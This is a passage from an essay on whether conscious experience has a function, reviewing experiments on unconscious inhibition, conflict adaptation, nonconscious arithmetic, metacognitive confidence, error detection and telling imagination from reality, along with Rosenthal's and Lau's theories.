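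When the visible shape meant "don't press", participants held back about 11 percentage points more often if the masked shape had meant the same. When the visible shape meant "press", a masked "don't press" shape slowed them by about 8 milliseconds. These effects were no smaller on trials where the rule had just changed.

The button presses alone do not show that the masked shape triggered stopping. In both comparisons, people did better when the masked shape matched the visible one, but the match may only have made the visible shape easier to recognise. Wokke and colleagues reject this explanation, but their better evidence comes from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They balanced matching and mismatching pairs, and masked shapes that meant "don't press" still produced more of the activity usually linked to stopping than those that meant "press".

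Unseen cues can also prepare people for a task. Lau and Passingham, in *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex* (2007), told volunteers at the start of each trial whether to judge the sound or the meaning of a word that was about to appear. An unseen cue for the other task made them perform worse. Kunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sometimes got no visible instruction and could choose either of two tasks. They tended to choose the one a masked cue indicated. Masked arrows can draw attention to one side of a screen, but in one study they did so only when participants were also shown visible arrows that predicted where a target would appear.

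Not all inhibition works this way. People are normally slower to respond to something in a place they have just attended to. *Unconscious information processing in executive control* summarises a study in which this slowing occurred only after visible cues. But the successful experiments refute the strong claim that an unseen signal cannot start to inhibit an action or prepare a task, and they count against Dehaene and Naccache's prediction as they stated it.

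The effects of the unseen signals still depended on conscious preparation. Participants had learned from instructions and visible examples what a square, an arrow or the word STOP meant. Wokke and colleagues note that the cue setting the rule was always visible in their experiment.

### Changing strategy after conflict

People adjust less easily when nobody has told them what a signal means or how to respond to it. Suppose someone has to say which way a large arrow points, and a small arrow appears just before it. She responds more slowly if the two arrows point in opposite directions. The small arrow usually affects her less on the trial after this kind of conflict, as if she had started to ignore it. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation.

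Kunde reported in 2003 that people adapted after small arrows only if they could see them. Van Gaal, Lamme and Ridderinkhof (2010), in *Unconsciously Triggered Conflict Adaptation*, suspected that the trace of an unseen arrow had faded during the gap of more than two seconds between Kunde's trials. They shortened the gap to less than 1.5 seconds and removed a warning click that might have let people's attention lapse.

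People now adapted to unseen conflict, though less than to seen conflict. Conflict from an unseen arrow reduced the effect of a visible small arrow on the next trial from 129 to 109 milliseconds, while conflict from a seen arrow reduced it from 115 to 67. However, although each of the 42 participants scored at chance when identifying the hidden arrows, the group was right 54.8% of the time, clearly above chance. The lower-scoring half, who averaged 50.1%, still adapted to unseen conflict, but selecting people by their scores risks the regression to the mean that Shanks warned about.

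The unseen arrows were also on the screen for only 14 milliseconds, compared with 129 for the visible ones. *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation* (Desender, Van Lierde and Van den Bussche, 2013) removed this difference. It used digits instead of arrows, showed the first digit for 33 milliseconds in both conditions, and masked it in only one. Conflict reduced the effect of the next masked digit from 20 to 8 milliseconds, and the effect of the next visible digit from 109 to 83.

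Without awareness, the reduction was about half as large in milliseconds but larger as a share of the original effect, at 60% compared with 24%. Unseen interference was smaller to begin with, so it is hard to say that people controlled it less well. The result is also rather fragile, because adaptation in the masked condition was not statistically significant when the analysis included neutral trials, in which an X replaced the first digit.

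Other experiments roughly matched the strength of seen and unseen interference and found a clearer difference. Kunde and colleagues describe one by Christian Frings and Dirk Wentura in which hidden and visible stimuli had almost the same immediate effect, but people adapted only to the visible ones. In another, a number appeared before the target, along with a coloured frame. With one colour, the number suggested the right response on 80% of trials, and with the other it was misleading on 80%. When people could see the number, it changed response times by 54 milliseconds with the mostly helpful colour and by 32 with the mostly misleading one. When the number was hidden, its overall effect was about the same, but the colour made no difference.

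These comparisons are fairer than most because the unseen stimuli were strong enough to influence the immediate response. They suggest that people have difficulty using unseen events to learn when information is misleading. But failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. Kunde and colleagues also suspect that journals publish exciting evidence for unconscious control more readily than evidence against it.

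People might also be aware of a conflict without being aware of what caused it. Someone who didn't see the small arrow may still notice that responding felt difficult. *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* cites a study in which people adapted only after trials on which they reported feeling a conflict. If that is generally true, adaptation to hidden arrows may depend on a conscious sense of difficulty, in which case the change in strategy would not be fully unconscious. People may also notice mistakes caused by hidden stimuli and respond more carefully afterward.

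The evidence is mixed on whether people slow down after mistakes they do not notice. In the stop-signal experiment, students responded more slowly after failing to obey a visible STOP, by about 27 milliseconds in the first session, but not after failing to obey a masked one. However, van Gaal and colleagues mention in their paper on conflict that they and others had found slowing after unnoticed mistakes elsewhere.

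*Dancing in the dark* argues that these exceptions are too few, and too unlike ordinary voluntary action, to show that consciousness controls what people do. They come from sessions with tens or hundreds of almost identical trials. It is reasonable to object to generalising from such repetitive tasks, but the experiments in which hidden signals worked used equally repetitive ones.

### Taking more than one step

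Hassin's bold claims for unconscious processing would gain strong support if people could do effortful arithmetic unconsciously. *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (Sklar, Levy and colleagues, 2012), with Hassin as senior author, reported that people could do this with sums hidden by continuous flash suppression.

In a typical trial, the hidden sum was 9 − 3 − 4 and people then responded to a visible number. They responded faster if the number was 2, the right answer, than if it was 3 or 5. This happened with subtraction but not with addition, which is surprising if people were working out the sums.

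In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Moors and Hesselmann (2017) found that the data supported nonconscious arithmetic much more weakly than the original analysis suggested. They allowed for variation between the numbers as well as between the participants, because people may respond faster to some numbers than to others for reasons unrelated to the hidden sum. Shanks adds that only three of the nine experiments by Sklar and colleagues included an objective test of awareness. He analysed one of them as an example of how choosing the "unaware" participants afterwards can mislead researchers.

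An apparent replication also failed. Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reports that Karpinski and colleagues published a paper confirming the result, then found an error in the template they had used to summarise the data. Once they corrected it, the evidence for unconscious arithmetic disappeared and the paper was retracted. Karpinski then submitted a revised version.

A different report from 2012 bears more directly on flexibility. It claimed that people could follow an invisible instruction to add digits, which would require setting up the task unconsciously as well as carrying it out. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No evidence for unconscious initiation and following of arithmetic rules*, ran two experiments with large samples and did not find the effect. They also mention that newer, larger studies failed to replicate earlier reports that people could unconsciously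 relate an object to the scene around it.

These failures fit with the finding that masked words had no detectable effect on decisions that took an additional step of reasoning. Unconscious reasoning in several steps may still be possible, but the experiments that seemed to demonstrate it do not provide reliable evidence. There is better evidence that unseen stop signals slow responses, which several studies support.

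### More confidence with the same accuracy

Most of these experiments compare a visible stimulus with a weaker hidden one. Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, instead used a matched-performance design. People's confidence in what they see depends mainly on the evidence for the answer they choose, and much less on the evidence against it. The researchers therefore showed participants overlapping stripes, one set tilted left and the other right, and asked which set was stronger. Strengthening both sets could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

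In the first experiment, this raised the confidence of 24 students from 2.17 to 2.42 on a four-point scale, with no overall change in sensitivity. The students then used the same stripes as a cue to press a key or hold back. They were no better at this with the stripes that had made them more confident, though they were slightly more inclined to press.

In another experiment, the stripes signaled whether students should judge letters or numbers. Stripes that inspired more confidence did not make them faster overall. They were a little faster when the task came 400 milliseconds after the stripes, but a little slower when it came 800 milliseconds after. Versions of both experiments with moving dots found no benefit either.

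The experiments are good evidence that a modest rise in confidence does not greatly improve control, but they may not have been able to detect a smaller benefit. In the first dot experiment, the researchers had to exclude five of the 19 participants to make accuracy similar, and the remaining participants' average confidence ratings were 2.44 and 2.40. There was little reason to expect such a small difference to affect anything else. The key-pressing task also depended mostly on telling left from right quickly. Since the researchers had already equalised people's ability to tell the two apart, an effect of confidence was unlikely to show up.

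The participants could also usually see the stripes and dots well enough to use them, so the results do not show whether people can control their actions equally well without any conscious experience of the signal.

### Rosenthal's argument from content

Rosenthal's argument against a function generalises from cases like that of the thirsty man, who goes to the kitchen because of what he wants and believes:

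1. Thoughts and desires are rational because of how their contents fit together.
2. They have these contents whether or not they are conscious.
3. They tend to cause one another, and to cause actions, in ways that reflect their contents.
4. So unconscious thoughts and desires will also tend to interact rationally, and their being conscious contributes little to this.

He supports the third step with theories according to which a thought's content consists partly in what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. For example, a thought would not be the thought that it is raining if it had no suitable connection with seeing rain or with wanting to stay dry.

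This shows that unconscious thinking can be rational, but not that it is as rational as conscious thinking. The content of thoughts determines which ones fit together, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will combine them. A woman might want to post a parcel and know that the post office closes at five, but still work until six because she never put the two together. A workspace theorist would say that conscious access helps people combine such thoughts. Rosenthal claims only that causal connections between thoughts reflect rational ones "to some extent".

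An experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby seems to show a benefit of consciousness. People see the word "reason", then the fragment "rea–", which they have to complete with any word except the one they saw. They usually succeed if they saw the word clearly, but tend to write "reason" if it was masked.

Rosenthal replies that people are following the instruction as they understand it. Since they do not think they saw a word, they have nothing to exclude. This explains their mistake without implying that an intention must be conscious to guide action. But it also means that they could not use the unseen word to carry out their intention, as the flexible-control claim predicts for perception. Jacoby's result does not refute Rosenthal's own argument, which does not cover perception.

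Rosenthal also relies on experiments that Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues published in 2006. These suggested that people make better complex choices, such as between products with many features, if they do not consciously deliberate about them. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested this "unconscious thought" advantage with 399 participants, under conditions meant to favour it, and found none. Their meta-analysis showed that the earlier positive results came from small studies. So this evidence no longer supports Rosenthal's claim that unconscious deliberation is often better.

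He still has the familiar experience of a solution coming to mind when one is thinking about something else. He also cites Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people often invent reasons for their choices. Their finding shows that people can be wrong about what guided them, but it doesn't rule out that being aware of their real reasons would have helped.

Dijksterhuis and colleagues also found that people do better at tasks with explicit rules, such as arithmetic, when they think consciously. Rosenthal attributes this to language. People learn the rules of arithmetic in words and apply them best by putting them into words, and he thinks that verbally expressed thoughts are always conscious in humans. On his view, verbalising makes the thinking both efficient and conscious, but being conscious does not add to the efficiency.

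*Unconscious information processing in executive control* summarises a study by Gaillard and colleagues that provides some evidence for this. People got worse at an exclusion task when the researchers interfered with their inner speech. But someone who puts a thought into words can also report it and reason from it, so Rosenthal's explanation is hard to separate from an explanation by access. Neither explanation requires that experience itself improves the reasoning.

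Rosenthal also appeals to Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people moved a finger whenever they wished and used a clock to report when they had decided to. Brain activity called the readiness potential began to build up about half a second before the movement, but people reported deciding only about a fifth of a second before it. Rosenthal concludes that an intention first causes the movement and only later becomes conscious. Libet thought that people could still consciously cancel the movement, as *Re-conceptualizing free will for the 21st century* notes, but Rosenthal replies that the decision to cancel may begin unconsciously too. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested instead that brain activity rises and falls at random, and that people move when it happens to cross a threshold. Averaging many recordings backwards from the movement would then produce a smooth rise, even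 if the brain had not decided on anything when the rise began. On either interpretation, the experiments concern when an intention, which is a kind of thought, becomes conscious. The participants could see the clock and understood what to do throughout, so the timing cannot show whether seeing or feeling something affects behaviour. *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area* adds that such small movements resemble the steps of a walk to work, which people may feel they decided on when they got up.

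### Where awareness still makes a difference

Hidden signals can direct attention, select a task or begin to stop an action if people already know how to use them. There is little reliable evidence that people can use hidden information to set up a new rule, exclude a particular answer or reason through several steps, or that they can learn unconsciously that one kind of cue is usually misleading. Adapting to a single unseen conflict is a borderline case.

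Kunde and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. One is that unconscious traces may be too weak or brief. People have to remember a conflict to adapt to it on the next trial, and they have to combine many trials to learn how often a cue misleads them. If so, the limit comes from the signal's strength and duration, and a longer-lasting trace might overcome it without becoming conscious.

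The other reason is that participants in a conflict experiment have no plan like "If STOP appears, don't press," which is specific enough for an unseen word to trigger. Nobody has told them what counts as a conflict or what to do about it, so they may have to notice the conflict before they can change their approach. Noticing something and using it to revise a plan is a clear case of access.

Neither explanation gives experience a role of its own. Weak signals explain the results less convincingly when seen and unseen stimuli have about the same immediate effect, as they did in Frings and Wentura's experiment. But the people who saw the stimuli could also think about them, so access could still explain why only they adapted.

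Block's imaginary patient with super-blindsight would allow a better test if he could reason about a number in his blind field as well as someone who saw it. If he learned to discount misleading numbers as quickly as that person, access would be enough for this kind of control. If he did not, that would be some evidence that seeing the number helps.

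## Does experience make self-monitoring possible?

People who change their approach after a conflict may first have to notice that the task felt difficult. This self-monitoring seems to depend on experience. One would think that a speaker who says "salt" when she means "sugar" corrects herself because she hears the wrong word.

Two claims about experience and monitoring are easily confused. The first is that experience makes monitoring possible, or at least better. The second is that monitoring makes a mental state conscious. Both imply that people will usually be conscious of the states they monitor, so finding experience and monitoring together does not favour either claim. But only the first gives experience a causal role in monitoring. If the second is right, the speaker consciously hears the word because her mind is already keeping track of what she hears.

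### Inner sense and higher-order thoughts

The philosophers David Armstrong and William Lycan defended the second claim by proposing that people perceive their own minds through an inner sense. Armstrong's example was a lorry driver who realises that he has driven for miles without being aware of it. The driver must have seen the road, because he stayed on it, but Armstrong thought he did not perceive his own seeing. Lycan described inner sense as attention directed inward. Both thought it was useful, and Armstrong suggested that it helps the mind coordinate its own activities.

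Rosenthal replaces the inner perception with a thought. On his theory, a perception of red is conscious when the person has a thought that she is seeing red, and that thought doesn't seem to her to come from inference. A woman whose therapist convinces her that she is angry with her brother, for example, may still not consciously feel angry. The higher-order thought is usually unconscious itself. It becomes conscious only if she has a further thought about it, which Rosenthal thinks happens when people introspect.

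In *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, Block objects that the higher-order theory builds experience out of parts that can all occur without it. People can have unconscious perceptions and unconscious thoughts about them, and he asks why combining the two should feel like anything. He compares the theory with an invented one on which thoughts about thoughts are conscious whenever the number of levels is prime. A higher-order theorist can reply that combinations often have properties their parts lack, but this does not explain why this combination should produce experience. Block also compares the theory with a biological view, on which experience is a brain state that sometimes leads to higher-order thoughts. On that view, such thoughts are among the effects of consciousness, as the first claim implies.

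### The monitor or the experience

Suppose, as Rosenthal holds, that the speaker perceives the wrong word and also has a thought that she is hearing it. If this thought leads her to correct herself, it is unclear what difference it made that the perception was conscious. When a store detective spots a shoplifter and calls the police, the detective's call leads to the arrest, and being seen changes nothing about the shoplifter. Likewise, a higher-order thought makes a perception conscious without changing it, and anything that happens because of the thought is an effect of the thought.

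A defender of inner sense can answer that experience still has effects. The speaker would not have corrected herself if nothing had monitored her perception, and on this view being monitored is the same thing as being conscious. That seems fair, but it gives experience no role beyond the monitoring itself, so the speaker's consciousness of her speech could not explain how she monitors it.

Rosenthal also allows that a higher-order thought can be wrong. Someone might think she is in pain when she is not, and he holds that it would then seem to her exactly as if she were. How things seem to her would depend only on the thought, which is another reason to attribute the effects to it.

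However, Rosenthal does not think that all monitoring produces consciousness. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, report his argument about the tip-of-the-tongue state. Someone trying to recall Elton John's real name may feel sure that she knows it. Her feeling is about a memory, but it does not make her aware of the name. Rosenthal concludes that metacognition and consciousness have little in common, apart from both requiring states about other states. This is consistent with his argument against a function for conscious thoughts, which is that their contents have their effects whether or not the thoughts are conscious.

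Experiments can therefore test only part of the dispute. If people can monitor processing that they do not experience, then monitoring something does not require experiencing it. That would also count against a simple inner-sense theory on which any monitoring makes a state conscious. It would not refute Rosenthal, who can say that the monitoring was of the wrong kind.

### Measuring how well people monitor themselves

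In a typical experiment, a person answers a question about a stimulus and then judges her own answer. She may rate her confidence, place a bet, or say whether she made a mistake. People who monitor themselves well are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong.

This ability is separate from being good at the task. Suppose Clara and David each get 75 of 100 answers right. Clara is confident about 80% of her correct answers and 30% of her errors, while David is confident about 60% of both. They play for points, and each passes whenever unsure. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 2, and a pass scores 0.

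| | Correct answers given | Errors given | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 60 | 7.5 | 60 − 15 = 45 |
| David | 45 | 15 | 45 − 30 = 15 |
| Always answering | 75 | 25 | 75 − 50 = 25 |

Clara's 7.5 errors are an average over many games. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above two in three. When David feels unsure, he still has a 75% chance of being right, so he loses points by passing. He would score higher if he ignored his confidence. Clara gains by passing because more than half of the answers she withholds would have been wrong.

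Comparing these percentages directly can mislead, because people's confidence tends to be more informative when they find a task easy. Researchers therefore often use a measure called meta-d′, the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence if she based her answers and her confidence on the same evidence. If a person's meta-d′ is below their actual sensitivity, d′, they make poor use of the evidence behind their answers when judging how confident to be.

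David's meta-d′ is 0, because his confidence carries no information about whether he is right. Clara's is higher than her d′. She is right 75% of the time with no bias towards either answer, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. If she used only the evidence behind her answers and was confident about 30% of her errors, she would be confident about only 62% of her correct answers. To reach her actual 80%, she would need a d′ of about 2.3, which is her meta-d′. Even with perfect use of the original evidence, she could expect only about 33 points in the game, but she earns 45. So she must be getting information that did not go into her answers, as can happen when people respond in a hurry and realise a moment later that they pressed the wrong button.

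A high meta-d′ doesn't show that someone is thinking about her own mind. Weak evidence tends to produce both wrong answers and low confidence, so a single signal about the stimulus could explain both. Fleming and colleagues therefore distinguish judging one's own response from representing one's own mental state, and they treat access as separate from both. They also note that brain damage can impair people's confidence judgements without impairing their performance, which suggests confidence and performance are at least partly separate in the brain.

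### Judging answers about unseen digits

In *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013) tested whether people can monitor their answers about something they did not see. They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and masked it after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. Participants pressed a button to say whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then reported whether they had seen it and whether they thought their answer was correct. The analysis included 13 people in each of two experiments.

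In the first experiment, people heard an unpleasant sound if they responded too slowly. When they said they had not seen the digit, they chose the right button only half the time, no better than guessing. Yet they could tell their correct answers from their errors slightly better than chance. This is probably because, as with Clara, they pressed the button too early and information about the digit continued to build up afterwards. In the second experiment, which was less rushed, both their answers and their judgements of those answers were slightly better than chance.

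This evidence for monitoring without awareness is not very strong. Participants could only answer "seen" or "unseen", and they set a strict criterion for "seen", so they may have faintly glimpsed some of the digits they called "unseen". The safest test is the shortest delay, at which participants could not detect whether a digit had appeared. At that delay, their judgements about their errors were only just better than chance in the first experiment and not reliably better in the second.

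They also needed encouragement to guess. In a pilot study, most people pressed "error" whenever they had not seen the digit, so Charles and colleagues explained that even a random answer would be right half the time and told participants to guess whether they had made a mistake. People may thus have some information about their mistakes on unseen digits without being inclined to use it. GY, the blindsight patient, similarly placed poorly informed bets on his answers in the blind field, though Charles and colleagues cite another study in which a patient's confidence in the blind field was better than chance.

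When participants did see the digits, they usually knew at once if they had made a mistake. Their brains also produced a signal called the error-related negativity, a brief change in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp within about a tenth of a second of a wrong response. The signal did not appear on unseen trials. At the 50-millisecond delay, the same display produced it only when people reported seeing the digit.

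This looks like error detection that requires experience, but participants were also far more accurate when they saw the digit, even at the same delay. To recognise a particular response as wrong, the brain needs some information about the right one, and in the first experiment it had little on unseen trials. People therefore got different information from the same display depending on whether they saw the digit. Only a design that matched performance across seen and unseen trials could show whether the signal depended on awareness or on better information.

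*Decoding the Dynamics of Action, Intention, and Error Detection* (Charles, King and Dehaene, 2014) explains the difference with two routes through the brain. A fast, unconscious route connects the digit to a hand movement. A slower, conscious route works out which button the instructions call for. If the hand moves first and the slower route then reaches the opposite answer, the mismatch reveals an error. The researchers tested this by using a computer to analyze brain recordings from six participants. On seen trials, they could identify the correct button from the recordings, even when the person had pressed the other one. On unseen trials, they could identify where the digit had appeared and which button the person had pressed, but not which button was correct.

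The recordings fit the theory, but they come from the rushed task. People were guessing on unseen trials in that task, so, unsurprisingly, researchers could not find the correct answer in their brain activity. Even if the slower route is always conscious, it contributes by making the right answer available for comparison with what the hand is doing, which is close to what access does.

The missing signal is also weaker evidence than it seemed. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, found that people can become aware of a mistake without producing this early signal. Awareness was related to a later signal, the error positivity. For about a decade, researchers also reported that the early signal was just as large for errors people failed to notice as for those they noticed, but Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological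 evidence for subliminal error processing?*, argued that this could no longer be taken for granted.

### Correcting mistakes without noticing them

People can see a stimulus clearly and still fail to notice their mistake. Being unaware of the mistake, rather than of the stimulus, provides better evidence that correction can happen without awareness of the mistake.

Sometimes the muscles for the wrong response become active, but the person stops in time and gives the right one. *Detecting and correcting partial errors* notes that these slips produce the early error signal but not the later one that accompanies noticed errors, which suggests that people are mostly unaware of the slips. In a study of skilled typists, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly corrected some mistakes on the screen and inserted others. The typists tended to believe the screen, but their fingers slowed down after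 the mistakes they had really made. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* adds evidence that typists can even repair an error without being aware that they did.

So people can correct an error without experiencing it, at least in tasks they have practised for years. Whatever compares the intended letter with the finger's movement seems to do so without the typist experiencing the mismatch. But these cases don't show that the typists could have managed without any conscious experience, because they heard or read the words they were typing and could feel the keys.

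### Learning from one's own brain activity

Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020), in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, tested whether people could learn to use information in their own brain activity. While each of 18 volunteers lay in a scanner looking at a blank screen, a computer sorted the activity in part of the brain into one of two classes. The volunteer then watched dots moving at random, said which way they seemed to move, rated her confidence, and chose between two gambles. One gamble paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The volunteers weren't told that the better gamble depended on how the computer had classified their brain activity before the dots appeared.

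People chose the better gamble on 52.4% of trials in the first session, which could have been luck, and on 53.9% in the second, which probably was not. They were no better than chance at saying which of the two directions the computer had assigned to the trial. In a final session, the dots actually moved in a direction that revealed the answer. Sixteen of the 18 people then worked out the rule, and they chose the better gamble about 71% of the time.

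Monitoring seemed to help in the earlier sessions. People whose confidence had tracked their accuracy well in a test a week earlier tended to gamble better, with a correlation of 0.56. By the second session, people also chose better on trials where they were more confident about the dots. Cortese and colleagues suggest that confidence may help the brain search its own activity for what predicts a reward. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so successful learning might instead have raised confidence.

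The effect is small, and nobody checked whether the two classes of brain activity felt different. A participant might have experienced being slightly more alert, or thinking of something else, without realising that this had anything to do with the gamble. Participants also reported their confidence, so they could access the result of at least some of the monitoring. The experiment does suggest that this result can carry information about brain activity that people could not identify or describe.

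### What confidence does

If confidence helps people make better decisions, it should affect their decisions even when their accuracy stays the same. Raising confidence did little to improve task control in Koizumi's experiments. Deciding whether to look for more information is a more promising case, because a person who doubts her first answer has an obvious reason to look again.

Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, found such an effect. Participants judged the average colour of a set of shapes. This is hard when the average is close to the boundary between red and blue, or when the shapes vary widely in colour. The researchers adjusted the two kinds of difficulty so that people were equally accurate with both, but people were less confident when the colours varied widely, and they asked for further information more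 often. The experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 found the same thing.

Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, looked for this link in brain activity. Participants won 5 points for a correct final answer and lost 5 for an error, and they could pay 1 point to see an easier version of the display. A second look was worth it only if it raised their chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. The researchers trained a computer to tell high from low confidence in brain recordings. It could then use activity that followed the first answer to predict, on other trials, whether people would ask to look again. This time the two kinds of display did not differ significantly in confidence, and accuracy was not fully matched, so the results connect confidence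 with looking again but do not repeat the 2018 study's fair comparison.

That comparison doesn't establish that confidence causes the decision to look again, because a display of mixed colours might both lower people's confidence and directly make them want another look. The later finding that activity related to confidence predicted people's choices makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

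Even if confidence explains the results of these experiments, the participants could always report it. Nobody has compared people who *feel* unsure with people whose brains contain an equally informative signal of uncertainty that they do not feel. The studies support the claim that confidence has a function, but whether feeling it matters remains open.

Confidence can also have a function without always being helpful. In the 2018 study, people were equally accurate with both displays, so their extra doubt about the mixed colours was partly misplaced. Misplaced certainty can be worse. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, a study of how people diagnose diseases, those given a little relevant knowledge asked for further information about 15 percentage points less often than those given none, and about 22 points less often than those given more.

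Confidence may be most useful when people share it. Fleming and colleagues describe experiments in which two people judged the same faint stimulus and discussed any disagreement. If they could see about equally well, the pair did better than either did alone, even without being told who had been right. If one saw much less well than the other, working together made things worse. This benefit of monitoring depends on people telling each other how sure they are, so it comes through access and report.

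A brain's estimate of how sure it is might substitute for external feedback, which would be a benefit that does not depend on communication. *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* proposes that people learn from the difference between the confidence they have and the confidence they expected, much as they would learn from an unexpectedly large or small reward. The model represents confidence as a number and works the same way whether or not anyone feels that confidence.

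### When the feeling and the process separate

Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, review evidence that a feeling of knowing or of certainty often does not directly reflect how well one's memory or perception is working. The psychologist Endel Tulving coined the name "doctrine of concordance" for the assumption, which he thought was wrong, that what people know, what they do and what they experience generally agree. People with amnesia, for example, can behave in ways that show they have retained something they have no experience of remembering.

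Schwartz and Cleary go further and argue that feelings and behaviour can have different causes. A person may fail to recall a word because she cannot retrieve its form. But her feeling that it is on the tip of her tongue can come from something other than the strength of the missing memory, such as the familiarity of the question or related facts that have come to mind.

Their account of familiarity raises a harder problem for anyone who thinks such feelings guide the mind. They suggest that when a scene resembles something in memory, an unconscious process detects the match and turns attention inward to search for the source. If the search finds nothing, the person notices that she is still searching, and this is when the scene feels familiar. On this account, the feeling of familiarity results from the search, so it cannot be what prompted her to search.

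Schwartz and Cleary present this as a hypothesis, and other feelings may come earlier. The feeling could also have later effects, such as making someone keep trying to recall the name or ask a friend. Cases where the feeling doesn't match the underlying process can help test this. If people keep searching for a name that feels close when their memory contains nothing of it, a memory of the name cannot be why they keep searching. Researchers would still have to separate the effects of the feeling from those of the process that produces it, and from those of the person's ability to act on the judgement that she knows the name.

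### Telling perception from imagination

A more basic kind of monitoring concerns whether something is there at all. Someone who pictures a tiger should not run away from it. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why brains have to distinguish imagination from reality in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*

In their example, a person deciding whether a couch will fit through her front door imagines turning it one way and then another, drawing on what she has learned about how objects look and move. If the brain had a separate system for imagination, it could not confuse imagination with perception, but it would need a second copy of all that knowledge. A temporary copy of the couch alone would not be enough, just as a photograph of a video game screen does not show what happens next. Reusing the perceptual system is more efficient, and brain recordings confirm that people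 do so. However, activity in that system might then come from the world or from imagination.

No single clue separates mental images from perceptions. Images usually have less sensory detail, but some are very vivid. People usually control what they imagine, but unwanted images also come to mind, and people also exert control when they pay attention to something real. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that the brain probably combines several clues.

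In the experiments so far, the strength of sensory activity seems to matter most in whether people judge something real or imagined. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* recounts a 1910 experiment in which the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to describe imagined objects while she projected dim pictures of those objects. They mistook the pictures for their own imagery. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) tested many people on just one trial each, because participants quickly learn that some of the stimuli are real. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judged something real if the combined signal was strong enough. Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023) points out that this works well most of the time because imagined signals are typically weak.

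Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, then looked for this signal with a brain scanner. Participants imagined sets of diagonal lines while the researchers sometimes projected faint real ones. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects and faces, reflected the combined strength of what they saw and what they imagined. When this activity was high, people tended to say the lines were real, even if they had only imagined them. Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* reports that the anterior insula, towards the front of the brain, was also more active on these occasions. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret the result to mean that higher regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus.

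Lau has built a theory of consciousness on this kind of monitoring. On his view, sensory activity becomes a conscious perception when a higher mechanism classifies it as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment, rather than as noise or imagination. This would closely connect consciousness with the ability to tell reality from imagination, which is useful because confusing the two is a disabling symptom of schizophrenia and some other disorders.

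But if Lau is right, the monitoring comes first. The mechanism assesses whether sensory activity is reliable, and the experience of seeing real lines results from that assessment. The monitoring, rather than the experience, would then enable the brain to tell perception from imagination. The same problem arises with Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts.

Imagination raises a separate difficulty. A person who pictures an apple knows that it isn't there but still has a conscious experience of picturing it, so judging something to be real can't be necessary for experiencing it. Lau can reply that the mechanism sorts signals into several kinds and that imagery is conscious in a different way from perception. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it ties experience less closely to correctly judging what is real.

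The scanner results do not establish the direction of causation either. Deciding that the lines were real might have increased activity in the fusiform gyrus, since higher regions send signals back to it. Participants also had to report whether the lines were real, so every judgement in the study was a case of access.

Something can even feel real to a person who knows that it is not. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, give the example of lucid dreaming, in which the dreamer realises that she is asleep but the dream still looks real. If she decides to step off a roof to see whether she can fly, she is acting on her knowledge that she is dreaming, despite how real the street below looks, though she may well still be frightened.

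## Do experiences produce further internal states?

If the dreamer on the roof is frightened, she may still step off and forget the dream before morning, so her fear may never show in what she does or reports. The remaining version of the claim concerns effects like this fear, which can be entirely internal.

Experiences often seem to produce further internal states. A woman waiting at traffic lights smells a bonfire, remembers a childhood holiday and wishes she could see her brother. By the time the lights change, she is thinking about work. Fitch and colleagues recall that Daniel Dennett thought people had neglected the question of what happens after something becomes conscious. The researchers look for the answer in behaviour, but what follows for this woman is mostly more thoughts and feelings.

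When a woman smells smoke and remembers a holiday, consciously smelling the smoke may have caused the memory, or her brain's processing of the smoke might have brought it back even if she had never noticed the smell. Memory is the easiest to test of the internal states that an experience might produce, because an experimenter can ask about it a few seconds later and mark the answer right or wrong.

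### Remembering something unseen

Working memory holds information for a few seconds, as when someone keeps a phone number in mind while dialling it. Many psychologists assumed that people are conscious of whatever it holds. Workspace theorists also expected the brain's response to an unseen stimulus to fade within a fraction of a second.

*Working Memory and Consciousness* describes four experiments from 2011 in which David Soto and colleagues challenged this. The researchers flashed a patch of tilted stripes, masked it, and asked people to remember the tilt. After a delay of up to five seconds, a second patch appeared, and people compared its tilt with the first. They also rated how well they had seen the first patch, from 1 (not at all) to 4. On trials rated 1, they still did better than chance in every experiment, including some with a distracting stimulus during the delay.

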